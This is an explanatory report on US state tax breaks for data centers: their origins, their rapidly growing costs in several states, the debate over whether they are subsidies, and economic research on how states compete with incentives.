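# Tax Breaks for Data Centers and the Pace of AI Development

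## What tax breaks do data centers get, and why do governments compete to offer them?

A data center is a building that houses servers and the power and cooling equipment they need. Data centers run email, video streaming and cloud storage, and AI companies use them to train and run their models. Since the late 2000s, most US states have offered tax breaks to companies that build data centers, mainly by waiving sales tax on the equipment inside. Many national governments also offer incentives.

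These tax breaks drew little attention for years, but the growth of AI has made data centers much larger and the tax breaks much more expensive. Texas and Virginia each forgo more than $1 billion in tax revenue a year, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026), and legislators in at least 25 states introduced bills in 2026 to repeal or restrict the subsidies. Data centers house frontier training, the training of the most capable AI models, so changing how states tax data centers might also affect how much those models cost and when they arrive.

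### What a data center contains

Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centers covers computer equipment and whatever keeps it running, but not the building. In a ruling on one company's purchases, the Virginia Department of Taxation (2010) exempted the servers, storage devices, routers, cabling and racks that handle the data. It also exempted the electrical substation, batteries and backup generators that keep the power on, and the chillers, cooling towers, pumps and water tanks that carry away the heat. It taxed roofs, light fixtures and fences.

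A data center's building can last for decades, but companies replace or upgrade the equipment inside every three to five years, according to JLARC's *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019), a study by the Virginia legislature's audit commission. Walczak (2026) writes in *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies* that operators of the most advanced sites move servers off the most demanding work within three years, then use them for lighter tasks for another two or three.

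Google, Microsoft and Facebook build data centers for their own services, and JLARC calls these enterprise sites. A colocation site belongs to a landlord, who leases space to one or more tenants. The few companies that build on the largest scale, such as Amazon and Google, are called hyperscalers. Their sites made up 37 percent of the market by July 2024 (Lipin and Mottram 2026, *Sales Tax Incentives for Data Centers*).

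Data center tenants often bring their own servers, so a tax exemption for owners alone can miss much of the spending. Virginia opened its exemption to tenants in 2012. By June 2017, 10 enterprise or single-user sites, 14 landlords and 135 tenants were using it. Texas still limits its exemption to buildings with a single tenant.

### The kinds of tax break

A sales tax exemption lets a data center buy servers and other equipment without paying sales tax, or the matching use tax that states charge on goods bought out of state. In return, Virginia requires an investment of at least $150 million and 50 new jobs that pay at least one and a half times the local average wage. The company signs an agreement with the state's development agency, receives an exemption certificate, and must repay the tax it saved if it misses its targets. Minnesota makes the buyer pay the tax first and then claim a refund.

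A property tax abatement reduces the yearly tax on land, buildings or equipment for a set number of years. Montana, for example, cuts the tax on a data center's equipment by 75 percent for 10 or 20 years.

States can also give data centers a less obvious break through income tax rules. A state can tax only a share of a national company's profit, and the traditional formula bases that share on how much of the company's property, payroll and sales are in the state. A data center raises the share because it adds a lot of property in a place where the company may have few customers. Virginia lets companies that invest at least $150 million in their own data center use sales alone to set the share. If a company has 12 percent of its property, 3 percent of its payroll and 3 percent of its sales in one state, a simple average of the three makes 6 percent of its profit taxable there, while the sales-only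 rule makes 3 percent taxable.

Governments also help with power and land. Eleven states waive sales tax on the electricity that data centers use, according to Miller's *State Responses to Data Center Growth* (2026). Large companies can also negotiate lower rates directly with utilities, a practice Good Jobs First criticizes in *Shutting Down Data Center Subsidies*. In Lenoir, North Carolina, the effort to attract a Google data center included assembling 41 parcels of land, according to Site Selection's *Google Arrival Boosts a North Carolina County* (2007). The federal government also lets companies write off equipment quickly against their income tax, wherever in the country they install it.

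### Why the sales tax exemption matters most

All 37 states in Miller's February 2026 count offered a sales tax exemption, but only five offered partial property tax abatements. The second figure probably omits many property tax breaks, because states such as Indiana and Mississippi leave those to cities and counties, according to the Reason Foundation's *Data center taxation should be guided by sound policy, not short-term gains* (2026).

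Most of the money spent on a data center goes into equipment, which the owner has to keep replacing. Walczak (2025), in *State Taxation of Data Centers*, found that a data center's state and local tax burden depends heavily on how a state treats equipment under its sales and property taxes. In Walczak's example, a site with $1 billion of investment, taxed at the average combined state and local rate, would owe about $58.3 million in sales tax in its first year and $9.7 million in an average year after that, as it replaced servers. Over ten years, the total would be roughly $146 million.

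Walczak considers an exemption for business equipment ordinary tax treatment, not a subsidy, and stresses that the later payments alone would take 29 percent of the site's profit. That percentage is based on an assumed profit of $33 million a year and would be smaller at a more profitable site. The tax bill does not depend on profit, and its largest installment is due in the first year.

Replacement purchases account for a large part of the value of sales tax exemptions. When Washington State ended its exemption for replacement servers, the governor's office projected $60 million a year in extra revenue. It expects a little more than $25 million from ending the remaining exemption for new data centers, according to *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* (Robinson, 2026). Income tax breaks cost far less, at least in Virginia. JLARC expected the sales-only income tax formula to cost the state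 $100,000 in fiscal 2019, compared with an estimated $86.5 million for the sales tax exemption a year earlier.

### How the contest began

A few states had data center tax exemptions before 2008, but the competition between states that spread them began with two projects in North Carolina. In November 2005 a consultant for Google approached the state's commerce department. Over the next 13 months Google also considered sites in New York and South Carolina, used cover names such as Tapaha Dynamics, and required local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. It chose Lenoir, a town of about 18,000 in a county where furniture employment had fallen from 9,500 to about 5,300 since 2000.

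The town and county waived all of Google's business property tax and 80 percent of its real estate tax for 30 years, SecurityInfoWatch reported, and the legislature removed sales tax on electricity and some other expenses. Good Jobs First, a group that campaigns against such deals, estimates that the local tax breaks are worth about $165 million and the state ones about $89 million. Google planned to invest $600 million and create up to 210 jobs.

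Rhett Weiss, who helped lead the negotiations for Google, told Site Selection that the tax cuts only put North Carolina "on par with other states," and that without them Google would have done better to expand elsewhere. Weiss cited Oregon, where Google already had a similar data center. Google was still looking for sites in other states at the time, so it had an incentive to make this argument. But the comparison was fair, because Oregon has no sales tax and could offer the same relief on equipment without passing a law.

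Virginia enacted its first exemption in 2008, becoming the seventh state to do so. The legislature wrote it narrowly to attract one data center. The project had to be in a locality with unemployment above 4.9 percent, create 100 jobs at twice the local average wage, and sign its agreement with the state within the calendar year.

Then Apple came looking for a site, and North Carolina and Virginia bid against each other. According to e-mails that North Carolina later released and the trade publication Data Center Knowledge summarized, a state commerce official warned colleagues on March 28, 2009 that Apple was stepping up its talks with Virginia and would be back there within days. Two days later an Apple representative sent North Carolina's commerce secretary suggested wording for a change in the corporate income tax. The bill reached a Senate committee in May. The governor signed it on the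 morning of June 3 and announced Apple's $1 billion data center the same day, in the North Carolina Department of Commerce's *Gov. Perdue Welcomes Apple to North Carolina* (2009). The North Carolina General Assembly's *Session Law 2009-54* (2009) let qualifying companies use the sales-only formula. "They were willing to go to Virginia if we didn't accommodate," State Senator David Hoyle said in The Daily Tar Heel's *Tax breaks attract Apple to N.C. create more jobs* (2009).

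Estimates of how much Apple received vary. The Daily Tar Heel valued the state law at $46 million over ten years. A UNC School of Government table, which uses Good Jobs First's figures for combined state and local commitments, lists $320.7 million for 50 jobs, or about $6.4 million per job. The same table lists $279 million for Dell in 2004 for a computer factory with 1,700 jobs, or about $164,000 per job.

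*Virginia Passes Data Center Tax Incentives* (Miller, 2009) reported in mid-May that both houses had approved a broad exemption in April, weeks before Apple's choice of North Carolina became public. Accounts of Virginia's response tend to reverse this order. Data Center Frontier's *Virginia Extends Data Center Economic Incentives*, for example, says the state introduced incentives after Apple had picked North Carolina. Each state was already considering the other as it legislated. Virginia's lawmakers returned to the exemption in 2010, knowing they had lost Apple, and the version that took effect that July also covered chillers, generators and wiring. JLARC describes it as partly an effort to compete with North Carolina.

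The incentives then spread quickly. Seven states had them in 2009, by Data Center Frontier's count, and 27 did by the time Virginia extended its own to 2035. McWard (2026), in *Data Centers*, counted 38 in May 2026 for the National Conference of State Legislatures. Other totals vary with the definition. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities finds some form of subsidy in 40 states. Walczak also counts 38, but includes five states that have no general state sales tax and leaves out Arizona and Ohio, which had paused their exemptions. The other 33 states in that count levy a sales tax but waive or refund it on new data center equipment, though Washington's exemption no longer covers replacements.

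### Why governments bid

Permanent jobs are the weakest reason for governments to compete for data centers. McWard estimates roughly 10 to 20 per data center, compared with as many as 1,500 jobs during construction. In JLARC's model of Virginia's economy, about two-thirds of the employment credited to the exemption came from building, equipping and re-equipping the sites rather than running them.

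Local governments have a better reason to compete, because they collect property tax from data centers. Loudoun County, the center of Northern Virginia's data center cluster, collected more than $154 million in fiscal 2018 from taxes on computer equipment alone. That is more than the estimated statewide cost of the sales tax exemption that year, though nobody can say how much of the equipment would have come to Loudoun anyway. Walczak adds that data centers need few local services in return. Much of the forgone sales tax would have gone to the state, while the county keeps the property tax, so counties can be keen on data centers even where the state as a whole loses money.

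Governments also want the prestige of a data center, especially in places that have lost an industry. Lenoir's city vehicle tags had once advertised it as the "Furniture Center," and Tim Sanders, a consultant who worked on the Google deal for the county, talked mainly about the need for some good news. Officials said the project had put the county on the map. Politicians can also take credit for a particular project, which they could not do with a general tax cut, because a company that wants the exemption usually has to sign an agreement listing its investment and jobs.

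States offer these tax breaks mainly because they fear losing projects to other states. Hoyle argued for the Apple law on the grounds that North Carolina had already lost a deal with Walt Disney and could not risk losing another. Andy Cvengros, who helps lead the data center practice at the property firm JLL, told Fortune (2025) that a state without incentives is "often a nonstarter" for hyperscalers. This is an industry view, but legislators hear it often and have little means of checking it. A state that refuses an exemption after a neighbor adopts one risks being dropped from developers' lists of possible sites. When all the neighbors have one, the exemption no longer gives any state an advantage, but each keeps giving up revenue to remain competitive.

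### Where data centers go, and how many get built

Google said it would have expanded elsewhere without North Carolina's tax breaks, and Apple's alternative was Virginia. In the accounts of these two deals, neither company threatened not to build at all. The tax breaks may well have decided which state got the data centers without increasing the number in the country.

Whether a tax break changes where a data center goes is a separate question from whether it changes how many get built. When a state draws a project from its neighbor, it gains investment that the neighbor loses, and the national total doesn't change. Tax breaks raise the total only if they make building cheap enough, in enough places, that companies go ahead with projects they would otherwise have dropped or delayed. Within the United States, the federal write-off can affect only the total, since it is worth the same in Virginia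 as in North Carolina. State exemptions could affect both location and the total. If nearly every state grants one, together they amount to a national discount on servers, and withdrawing them all at once would have a quite different effect from one state withdrawing its own.

The Reason Foundation argues that states misjudged the competition for data centers because the boom turned out far larger than anyone expected, with enough projects to go around. That argument is more relevant to where data centers get built than to how much total capacity gets built. The pace of AI development depends on the total capacity and when it starts running, because the same chips train the same models in any state.

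## How much do the tax breaks cost, and are they subsidies?

Georgia, Virginia, Texas and Ohio each forgo more than $1 billion a year in sales tax on data centers, and officials in all four had expected a small fraction of that. The published figures are hard to compare because some include only the state's share of the sales tax, while others also include the county and city share. Some are totals of what companies reported after buying equipment, and others are projections.

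### What the costliest states forgo

Virginia has the most detailed record, because operators must report their savings to the state every year. The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) puts their savings at $1.29 billion in fiscal 2024 and $1.94 billion in fiscal 2025, including local tax. Operators bought $33.2 billion of exempt equipment and software in fiscal 2025, so they saved about 5.9 percent of the price, close to Loudoun County's full 6 percent sales tax rate. State officials did not check the operators' reports.

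Other official counts for Virginia are lower. *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control* (LeRoy and Tarczynska, 2025) gives $732.8 million for fiscal 2024, from the state's audited accounts. JLARC put the figure for the same year at $1 billion, according to Axios' *Watchdog* (2025). Neither figure includes local tax. For fiscal 2025, Bloomberg Government reported a cost of $1.6 billion, about 16 times the state's initial annual projections, which implies a forecast of around $100 million. JLARC's newest total is $4.05 billion over the five years to June 2025 (Scott, 2026, *Data center sales tax break cost state $4 billion over 5 years*).

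When Texas created its exemption in 2013, lawmakers expected it to cost at most $14 million over a two-year budget (Gainey, 2026, *Texas lawmakers question whether multibillion-dollar data center tax break still benefits*). *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break* (Cobler and Mahajan, 2026) found that the state lost between $5 million and $30 million a year from 2014 to 2022, more than $150 million in 2023, and at least $1.3 billion in 2026. In February 2023 the state comptroller forecast a loss of $130 million for fiscal 2025, then raised that forecast to $1 billion 23 months later. These figures cover only state revenue, and Texas also exempts the largest projects from local sales tax, so the full cost is probably higher.

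Georgia made the largest revision. In May 2025 its budget office estimated that Georgia would waive $327 million in fiscal 2026, and within eight months it raised the estimate to $2.5 billion, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia’s sales tax breaks for data centers tally more than $2.5 billion* (2026). The higher figure covers state and local tax under two exemptions. For state tax under the main exemption alone, the Georgia Governor's Office of Planning and Budget cites an estimate of $474.2 million in 2025, rising to $866.7 million in 2030. Repealing only the main exemption could raise much less than the combined figure, because many data centers could still buy servers tax-free under the second, which covers computer purchases above $15 million by companies in certain industries.

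Ohio's tax exemption for data centers cost $4.4 million in 2016. The state's tax department forecast that it would cost $136 million in 2025, but the actual cost was $1.57 billion, according to CBS News' *Ohio data center tax break cost $1.4 billion more than expected*. That figure counts only the state's 5.75 percent tax. Local governments lost another $446 million, Signal Ohio (2026) reported, for a total of about $2 billion.

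Companies in Illinois reported $370.6 million in state and local exemptions for 2023, up from $10 million in 2020, but the state has since stopped publishing the yearly figure (Hong 2026, *Big tech is investing millions in data centers*). The Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity's *Data Center Investment Program 2025 Annual Report* instead estimates a total tax benefit of $666.6 million for all 34 approved projects. The department calculated this by multiplying the investment that companies had pledged by 6.25 percent. Thirteen of the 34 pledges were for exactly $250 million, the minimum the law requires. The pledges also cover only the first five years of agreements that can run for 20, so the estimate leaves out equipment replaced later. The exemptions reported for 2023 alone equal more than half of the estimate.

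| State | Latest official annual figure | Earlier official figure | Taxes counted in the latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | $2.5 billion (fiscal 2026, projected) | $327 million (forecast for the same year) | State and local |
| Virginia | $1.94 billion (fiscal 2025) | About $100 million a year (initial projection) | State and local |
| Ohio | $1.57 billion (2025) | $136 million (forecast for the same year) | State only; local tax adds $446 million |
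| Texas | $1.3 billion (fiscal 2026, projected) | $130 million (2023 forecast for fiscal 2025) | State only |
| Illinois | $370.6 million (2023) | $10 million (actual cost in 2020) | State and local |

### Why the forecasts failed

Lawmakers vote on the amount of a grant, but the cost of an exemption is the tax rate multiplied by whatever companies buy. LeRoy and Tarczynska found no state that limited how much one company could save or how much the state could lose in a year. An official in Ohio's development department wrote in an internal document, which Signal Ohio obtained, that the final cost "could be significantly higher" than the state's estimate because the exemption had no cap. Indiana's exemption can last 50 years and Wisconsin's has no end date, according to the American Economic Liberties Project (2025), a critic of the tax breaks.

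The cost also rises with the price of the equipment. AI data centers use graphics processors, which cost more than ordinary server chips, so the same exemption now saves the owner more tax per building. In Ohio, the state tax forgone in 2024 and 2025 implies about $37 billion of exempt purchases, which roughly matches the data center investment that Governor Mike DeWine cited for those two years in Fortune (2026). The forecast of $136 million for 2025 had implied about $2.4 billion of purchases that year.

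The cost recurs because data centers regularly replace their equipment. Georgia's budget officials assume that a data center replaces 20 percent of its equipment each year. At that rate, a site with $10 billion of equipment buys $2 billion of replacements a year, even if it is no longer growing. With a 6 percent tax rate, the state and its localities forgo $120 million a year on those purchases, and after five years they have forgone as much on replacements as on the original equipment. Wisconsin's Legislative Fiscal Bureau projected a similar pattern for four planned projects, with $1.5 billion of lost revenue during construction and $269 million a year afterward, or 18 percent of the construction figure.

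Most states wrote their rules before the AI boom, with much smaller data centers in mind. Ohio's $100 million minimum investment once limited the exemption to large projects, but nearly every new data center now meets it. Forecasters also relied on past claims, as Ohio did for 2025, when the cost almost tripled from the year before. Few companies had claimed Ohio's exemption before 2024, so the state could not publish earlier totals without exposing individual taxpayers, which made the trend hard for outsiders to notice.

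Some states did not even know how much the exemption had already cost. JLARC first estimated Virginia's cost for fiscal 2022 at $81 million, then changed its method and raised the estimate to $411 million. In *Economic Development Incentives 2025* (2025), JLARC attributes the large rise in its spending estimates to both better measurement and the industry's growth. Until 2022, Virginia collected data from companies only while they were working toward their initial investment and job targets, so it did not count the servers they later bought as replacements. Georgia commissioned an evaluation in 2022, but its researchers had no record of the exemption's use, according to the State of Georgia.

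The forecasts may now be more accurate, since they start from a much higher base. But the causes of the earlier errors all remain, and a forecast based on 2025 spending could be too high or too low if chip prices or construction change quickly.

### What states disclose

Much of what the public knows about these costs comes from the campaign group Good Jobs First. A 2025 report by LeRoy and Tarczynska, who work for the group, calls on states to cancel the data center exemptions. The group takes most of its cost figures from official documents, so others can check them, but its description of the exemptions as out-of-control spending is a political judgment.

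In April 2025 LeRoy and Tarczynska counted 32 states with data center tax breaks and found that 12 of them did not publish the cost. A year later their group counted 14 states that did not, including Indiana, North Carolina, Louisiana and Utah, according to States Newsroom's *Many states don’t report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026). A third report, by Tarczynska in 2026, also found 14 states without comprehensive annual figures, according to a press release reproduced by AutoInformed. By then Indiana had disclosed a total of $655 million. Wisconsin's projection became public only because a state senator asked for it.

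Some states cite taxpayer confidentiality as a reason for not publishing their losses, as Ohio and Indiana did when few companies were claiming the tax breaks. In others, no agency collects the data. A state exemption usually waives county and city sales taxes too, but local governments may not know how much they lose, even when the state knows its own loss. Georgia's budget office expects localities to lose $1.1 billion in fiscal 2026, but most states don't publish local estimates.

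Good Jobs First argues that most of the states that don't disclose the revenue they lose are breaking an accounting rule. The Governmental Accounting Standards Board, a private organization, sets financial reporting standards for US state and local governments. Its Statement 77, issued in 2015, requires governments that follow those standards to report revenue lost to tax abatements in a note to their annual financial statements. The rule defines an abatement as an agreement in which a government gives up tax revenue and a company promises to do something in return, such as investing or hiring. Good Jobs First wants states to publish the missing figures back to fiscal 2017, according to WRHI (2026).

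The argument is convincing for states such as Virginia and Illinois, where companies sign agreements with investment and job targets. Virginia does report the exemption in its annual accounts. The rule is harder to apply where a company qualifies without promising anything. New York and West Virginia exempt all data center equipment automatically, so they have no agreements to report. According to the Illinois department's survey of rival states, North Carolina, one of the 14 states, generally doesn't require companies to qualify in advance. Its duty to disclose is therefore less clear. Its governor has cited a cost of up to $57 million a year.

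Agreements also need enforcing. By July 2026, Texas had approved 138 data centers for its exemption but had audited only 20, six of which were out of compliance, according to Cobler (2026), *Texas’ multibillion-dollar sales tax exemption for data centers is growing*.

### Is the exemption a subsidy?

Walczak's July 2026 defense of the exemptions, published by the National Taxpayers Union, an advocacy group, is based on the purpose of a sales tax. Most economists think a sales tax should apply to what households buy, not to what businesses buy to produce it. If a state taxes a server, the data center passes some of that cost on to a cereal maker that uses cloud software, which passes some of it on to a grocery store, which passes it on to shoppers. The shoppers would then pay a hidden tax on groceries, which most states don't tax, and would be taxed twice on goods that the state does tax.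 Value-added taxes, which most other rich countries use, avoid this problem because each business gets credit for the tax it has paid on its purchases.

States already follow this principle for factories. Walczak finds that 41 of the 45 states with a sales tax exempt manufacturing machinery by right, and the other five states have no state sales tax. Only New York and West Virginia exempt every data center in the same way. Texas forgoes $11.5 billion a year by exempting factories and far less by exempting data centers, yet the factory exemption draws little public objection by comparison. The factory figure includes materials as well as machinery, so the two amounts are not fully comparable. Walczak thinks states caused the confusion themselves by presenting an ordinary exemption as a reward for investment.

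Critics answer that the data center exemption is selective, negotiated and unbudgeted. Ohio offers it only to projects of at least $100 million, Virginia generally requires $150 million and Illinois $250 million. A smaller company can buy the same server and pay the full tax. These minimums are hard to reconcile with the principle that no business should pay sales tax on its equipment. Walczak accepts this point and would prefer an exemption by right for all data centers, so the principle supports a broader exemption than most states now have.

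The complaint about negotiation applies better to some states than others. LeRoy and Tarczynska themselves call approval "virtually automatic" in most states, because the law sets the conditions and almost every new project meets them. In Ohio, however, a state board can decide to waive all or part of the tax. Signed agreements may also protect a data center's tax break for decades, whereas a legislature can end the factory exemption for every company at once. According to Schiller (2026), in *Ohio has bipartisan models for changing course on data center tax breaks*, the repeal that Ohio lawmakers passed in 2025 and the governor vetoed would have left existing deals in place, even for new buildings. Walczak argues that these agreements are a reason not to repeal the tax breaks, because states that break their promises may scare off other investors.

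The data center exemption is unbudgeted, but that hardly distinguishes it from ordinary tax policy. Lawmakers don't vote on the factory exemption each year either, and it has no cap. The fair criticism is that states adopted the data center exemption expecting it to cost a few million dollars and have had few chances to reconsider it now that it costs billions.

The economic theory is also less decisive than it sounds. Walczak cites a 1971 paper by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed that a government should leave production untaxed if it can set the right tax on every final good and tax away pure profits. No state can do that. Many states don't apply sales tax to a large part of household spending, and households pay nothing for search engines and social media that run on advertising. Walczak estimates that such free services make up about 15 percent of data centers' output and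 argues that taxing all servers to reach them would be a crude remedy. This argument is reasonable for cloud services sold to other businesses, but weaker for a chatbot subscription sold to a household in a state that doesn't tax digital services, because that state taxes neither the server nor the subscription.

A state that exempts equipment also has to raise money elsewhere. Walczak cites a study which found that cutting state taxes on business purchases by a quarter would increase a state's capital by 1.2 percent and its output by 0.4 percent, assuming the state made up the revenue with a higher sales tax rate on everything else. A state may accept that trade for a larger economy, but shoppers would pay more in sales tax.

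Whether the exemption counts as a subsidy therefore depends on the comparison. A data center is treated like a factory, but with more paperwork, and it gets a discount compared with a small company that buys a few servers. The label doesn't change the price of a server, so it doesn't affect what an AI company pays to train a model.

### Forgone revenue is not the same as lost revenue

States calculate forgone revenue by applying the tax rate to everything data centers bought. That overstates the loss if some data centers would have gone elsewhere without the exemption, because the state could not have taxed their equipment. The but-for share is the share of subsidized projects that would not have come without the tax break. If it is 90 percent, as Virginia's tax department assumes, Virginia and its localities lost about $194 million of the $1.94 billion in forgone revenue for fiscal 2025.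 If it is 30 percent, the share that the Georgia Governor's Office of Planning and Budget uses for Georgia, they lost about $1.36 billion.

The projects that came because of the exemption also pay other taxes, which offset part of the loss. Virginia's tax department estimates that investments made in fiscal 2024 and 2025 will bring in $5.3 billion of state and local revenue over five years, compared with $3.2 billion in forgone sales tax. But companies would have made some of those investments in Virginia anyway, and on those the state and its localities would have collected both the sales tax and the other revenue. On these figures, they come out ahead only if more than about 38 percent of the investment came because of the exemption.

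About two-thirds of the $5.3 billion would go to local governments, mostly from property taxes. JLARC staff found that the exemption returned only 22 cents in state revenue for every dollar forgone, according to Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026).

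## What does the record of states bidding for factories show?

US states bid for car and chemical plants long before they bid for data centers. Economists have theories about how this bidding could leave every state worse off, and have tested them by comparing places that won a plant with places that narrowly lost one.

### Why competing governments may tax too little

The economist Wallace Oates argued in 1972 that governments competing for business would keep taxes too low to pay for the services their residents wanted. In 1986 John Wilson, and separately George Zodrow and Peter Mieszkowski, turned this argument into mathematical models.

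In a simple version, a country has a fixed amount of capital, meaning buildings and machines, and many small, identical jurisdictions. Each one taxes the capital inside its borders to pay for public services. Investors move capital until it earns the same everywhere after tax:

f′(k) − t = r

Here k is the capital per resident in one jurisdiction, f′(k) is what one more unit of capital would produce there, t is the tax per unit, and r is the after-tax return that investors can get elsewhere. A small jurisdiction can't change r. If it raises t, capital leaves until the remaining capital is productive enough to cover the higher tax and still earn r. Investors end up no worse off, and residents bear the cost because workers with less equipment earn lower wages.

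The jurisdiction also has less capital to tax. Suppose that raising the tax by 1 percent drives out η percent of the capital. A tax increase that costs residents $1 brings in only 1 − η dollars, so each dollar of revenue costs them 1/(1 − η) dollars. If η is 0.2, a dollar of revenue costs $1.25, and the government should build a school only if residents value it at $1.25 or more per dollar spent. But other jurisdictions now tax the capital that left, and their gain equals the revenue the first one lost. For the country as a whole, a dollar of revenue costs only a dollar. Each government ignores the others' gains, so all of them turn down schools worth building. They would be better off if they raised taxes together.

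Other economists have set out conditions under which competition works well. Charles Tiebout argued in 1956 that households choose among communities as shoppers choose among stores. If people can move freely, know what each community offers and have many to choose from, and if one community's services don't affect its neighbors, competition gives residents the services they are willing to pay for. In 1988 Oates and Robert Schwab applied similar reasoning to business investment. They found that a jurisdiction that can tax its residents directly has no reason to tax capital beyond the cost of the services businesses use, and that competition is then efficient. The result doesn't hold if the government can tax only capital, if officials want bigger budgets than residents do, or if residents have conflicting interests.

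States meet these conditions only in part, because they tax residents' incomes and purchases but also depend on business taxes. So the theory alone doesn't show that a tax break for data centers is a mistake. If data centers need few public services, as Walczak argues, Oates and Schwab's reasoning would support taxing them lightly.

### Bidding for a single plant

These models assume that a government sets one tax rate for all capital, but governments usually negotiate with a single company over a large plant. Dan Black and William Hoyt modeled this as an auction in 1989. Slattery's *Subsidy Competition as an Auction* (2023) builds on their work with an example of two states.

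State A would gain $80 million from winning a plant, counting everything its government values, such as jobs and tax revenue. State B would gain $100 million. Before any subsidy, the company would earn $50 million in A and $40 million in B. If neither state can offer a subsidy, the company chooses A, and the company and State A together gain $130 million.

Now let the states bid. State A will offer up to $80 million, the full value of the plant to it, which would give the company $130 million. State B can beat that by offering slightly more than $90 million, since the company earns $40 million there. B wins and keeps just under $10 million. The total rises to $140 million because the plant has gone to the state that values it more. But the two states together now have $10 million instead of $80 million, and the company has $130 million instead of $50 million. (Slattery's paper divides the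 no-bidding total differently, but the split given here follows from its own figures.)

The outcome depends on how much State B values the plant. The table adds two other values to the original example.

| Case | Location | Subsidy | Winning state keeps | Company gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bidding | A | None | $80 million | $50 million | $130 million |
| Bidding, B values the plant at $85 million | A | $75 million | $5 million | $125 million | $130 million |
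| Bidding, B values the plant at $100 million | B | $90 million | $10 million | $130 million | $140 million |
| Bidding, B values the plant at $200 million | B | $90 million | $110 million | $130 million | $240 million |

When B values the plant at $85 million, bidding changes only who gets the money. State A pays $75 million for a plant it would have won for free. When B values it at $200 million, the states together do better with bidding than without it, because the plant is worth much more in B. In every case, the runner-up's best offer sets the price, so the winner keeps less when the competing states are more alike.

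In this auction no state pays more than the plant is worth to it. Furusawa, Hori and Wooton (2013) found in *A Race beyond the Bottom* that governments may bid more than that in an open auction.

Volkswagen's search for a US factory site in 2008 resembled this kind of auction. *Evaluating State and Local Business Incentives* (Slattery and Zidar, 2020) reports that the company considered 400 metropolitan areas, had 25 consultants working full time, and cut the list to 12 areas in seven states. Volkswagen chose Chattanooga, Tennessee, over Huntsville, Alabama, which is less than two hours away by car. The two states had the same corporate tax rate and similar labor laws. Alabama offered at least $386 million. Tennessee won with $558 million, made up of $200 million in state tax credits over 20 years, $200 million in local property tax abatements over 30 years, and land, roads, rail work and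 worker training.

### What a winning county gains

Tennessee officials predicted that Volkswagen's Chattanooga plant would create 14,000 jobs, including 2,000 at Volkswagen itself. Employment in making vehicles and other transportation equipment in Chattanooga's county rose from about 750 to nearly 3,500. Slattery and Zidar compared the county with Huntsville and found no sign of a wider increase in employment. A single pair of counties is weak evidence, especially during a recession, but studies of larger numbers of plants have used the same kind of comparison.

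Companies tend to choose places that are already doing well, so comparing a winning county with an average one would credit the new plant with growth that was coming anyway. *Identifying Agglomeration Spillovers* (Greenstone, Hornbeck and Moretti, 2010) instead compares winning counties with the one or two finalists each company rejected, as named in a regular feature of the trade magazine *Site Selection*. The study covers 47 large manufacturing plants that opened between the early 1980s and early 1990s, and 73 losing counties. For seven years before the openings, productivity at existing factories followed similar trends in both groups of counties. Five years afterward, it was 12 percent higher in the winning counties than in the losing ones.

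The best evidence for subsidizing a factory is the finding by Greenstone and colleagues that a new plant made existing factories nearby more productive. The company building the plant doesn't collect that benefit, so without a subsidy it may choose the wrong place. The gain was larger for factories that drew on the same workers or used similar technology, and there was little sign that it depended on trade between the new plant and its suppliers or customers. Wages rose too, so profits increased by less than productivity. The results varied widely and were negative in some counties, and a government can't tell in advance which result its subsidy will bring.

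Slattery and Zidar found much less in a newer set of 543 deals, made from 2002 to 2017, that together promised companies $82 billion. The average subsidy was about $160 million for 1,500 promised jobs. After a deal, the winning county had roughly 1,100 to 1,500 more jobs in the new plant's own industry than the runner-up, about as many as the company had promised. They found no clear increase in other industries, in total employment or in the share of residents with jobs. House prices fell by about 4 percent relative to the runner-up, though that result is barely significant and may reflect an earlier trend.

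Greenstone and colleagues selected plants by the size of the investment, while Slattery and Zidar selected them by the size of the subsidy. When Slattery and Zidar applied their own method to the plants from the older research, they too found benefits beyond the plant's industry. Large investments may benefit the surrounding area, but a large subsidy doesn't guarantee a large investment. Research by Patrick, which Slattery and Zidar cite, also found that the 12 percent estimate is somewhat sensitive to the choice of losing counties and the treatment of trends.

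Politics helps explain why states pay anyway. Slattery and Zidar found that states raised incentive spending per resident by more than 20 percent in half of the cases where a governor was up for reelection that year, compared with a fifth of other cases. Poorer counties also pay more. The average deal cost more than $350,000 per job in counties with average wages under $40,000, and less than $100,000 per job in counties with average wages above $100,000. The poorest places rarely compete, because companies don't consider them.

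### Would the plants have come anyway?

Nobody can observe where a company would have gone without a subsidy, so economists estimate it from the choices companies do make. Slattery (2025), in *Bidding for Firms*, applied the auction model to about 400 deals, using the winning subsidy and the runner-up in each to estimate what companies value in a location. For example, a state that raises its corporate tax rate by one percentage point must offer an average-sized manufacturer about $11 million more.

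Slattery then simulated a ban on these subsidies. About half of the companies chose a different state, according to Slattery's summary in Microeconomic Insights, *Bidding for Firms*. They earned more there, but governments valued them slightly less, so the combined gain to companies and states fell by about 4 percent. Nearly all the benefit of bidding went to the companies. The states paid out more than $40 billion but gained only about $13 billion in value from having the plants in different places.

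Counting what companies spend on site consultants cuts that small overall benefit from 4.3 percent to 1.2 percent, and the benefit quickly disappears if states overestimate what a plant is worth. The model also measures a plant's value to the state by what the government was willing to pay, which may include the plant's value to the governor's reelection campaign.

The simulation describes every state giving up subsidies at once, but a state that gave them up alone would fare much worse. In the auction model, the winning bid barely beats the runner-up's, so the company would almost always switch if only the winner withdrew its offer. A state considering repeal may therefore be right to fear losing most projects, even if a nationwide ban would move only half of them.

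Other researchers found that subsidies move fewer companies. Kim also estimated a model of states competing for companies and concluded that the competition mostly has no effect on overall welfare, because incentives do little to change where companies locate. Kim and Slattery both found that companies capture much of the money.

Mast (2017), in *Race to the bottom?*, studied competition among local governments rather than states. In New York State, 56 counties and 51 towns had agencies that could grant tax breaks to individual businesses. Mast compared towns near county borders with towns in the middle of the same county, because towns near a border have more rival agencies close by. One more agency within 25 kilometers raised the chance that a town would grant any tax break from 25 to 30 percent, and increased the total value of its tax breaks by more than half.

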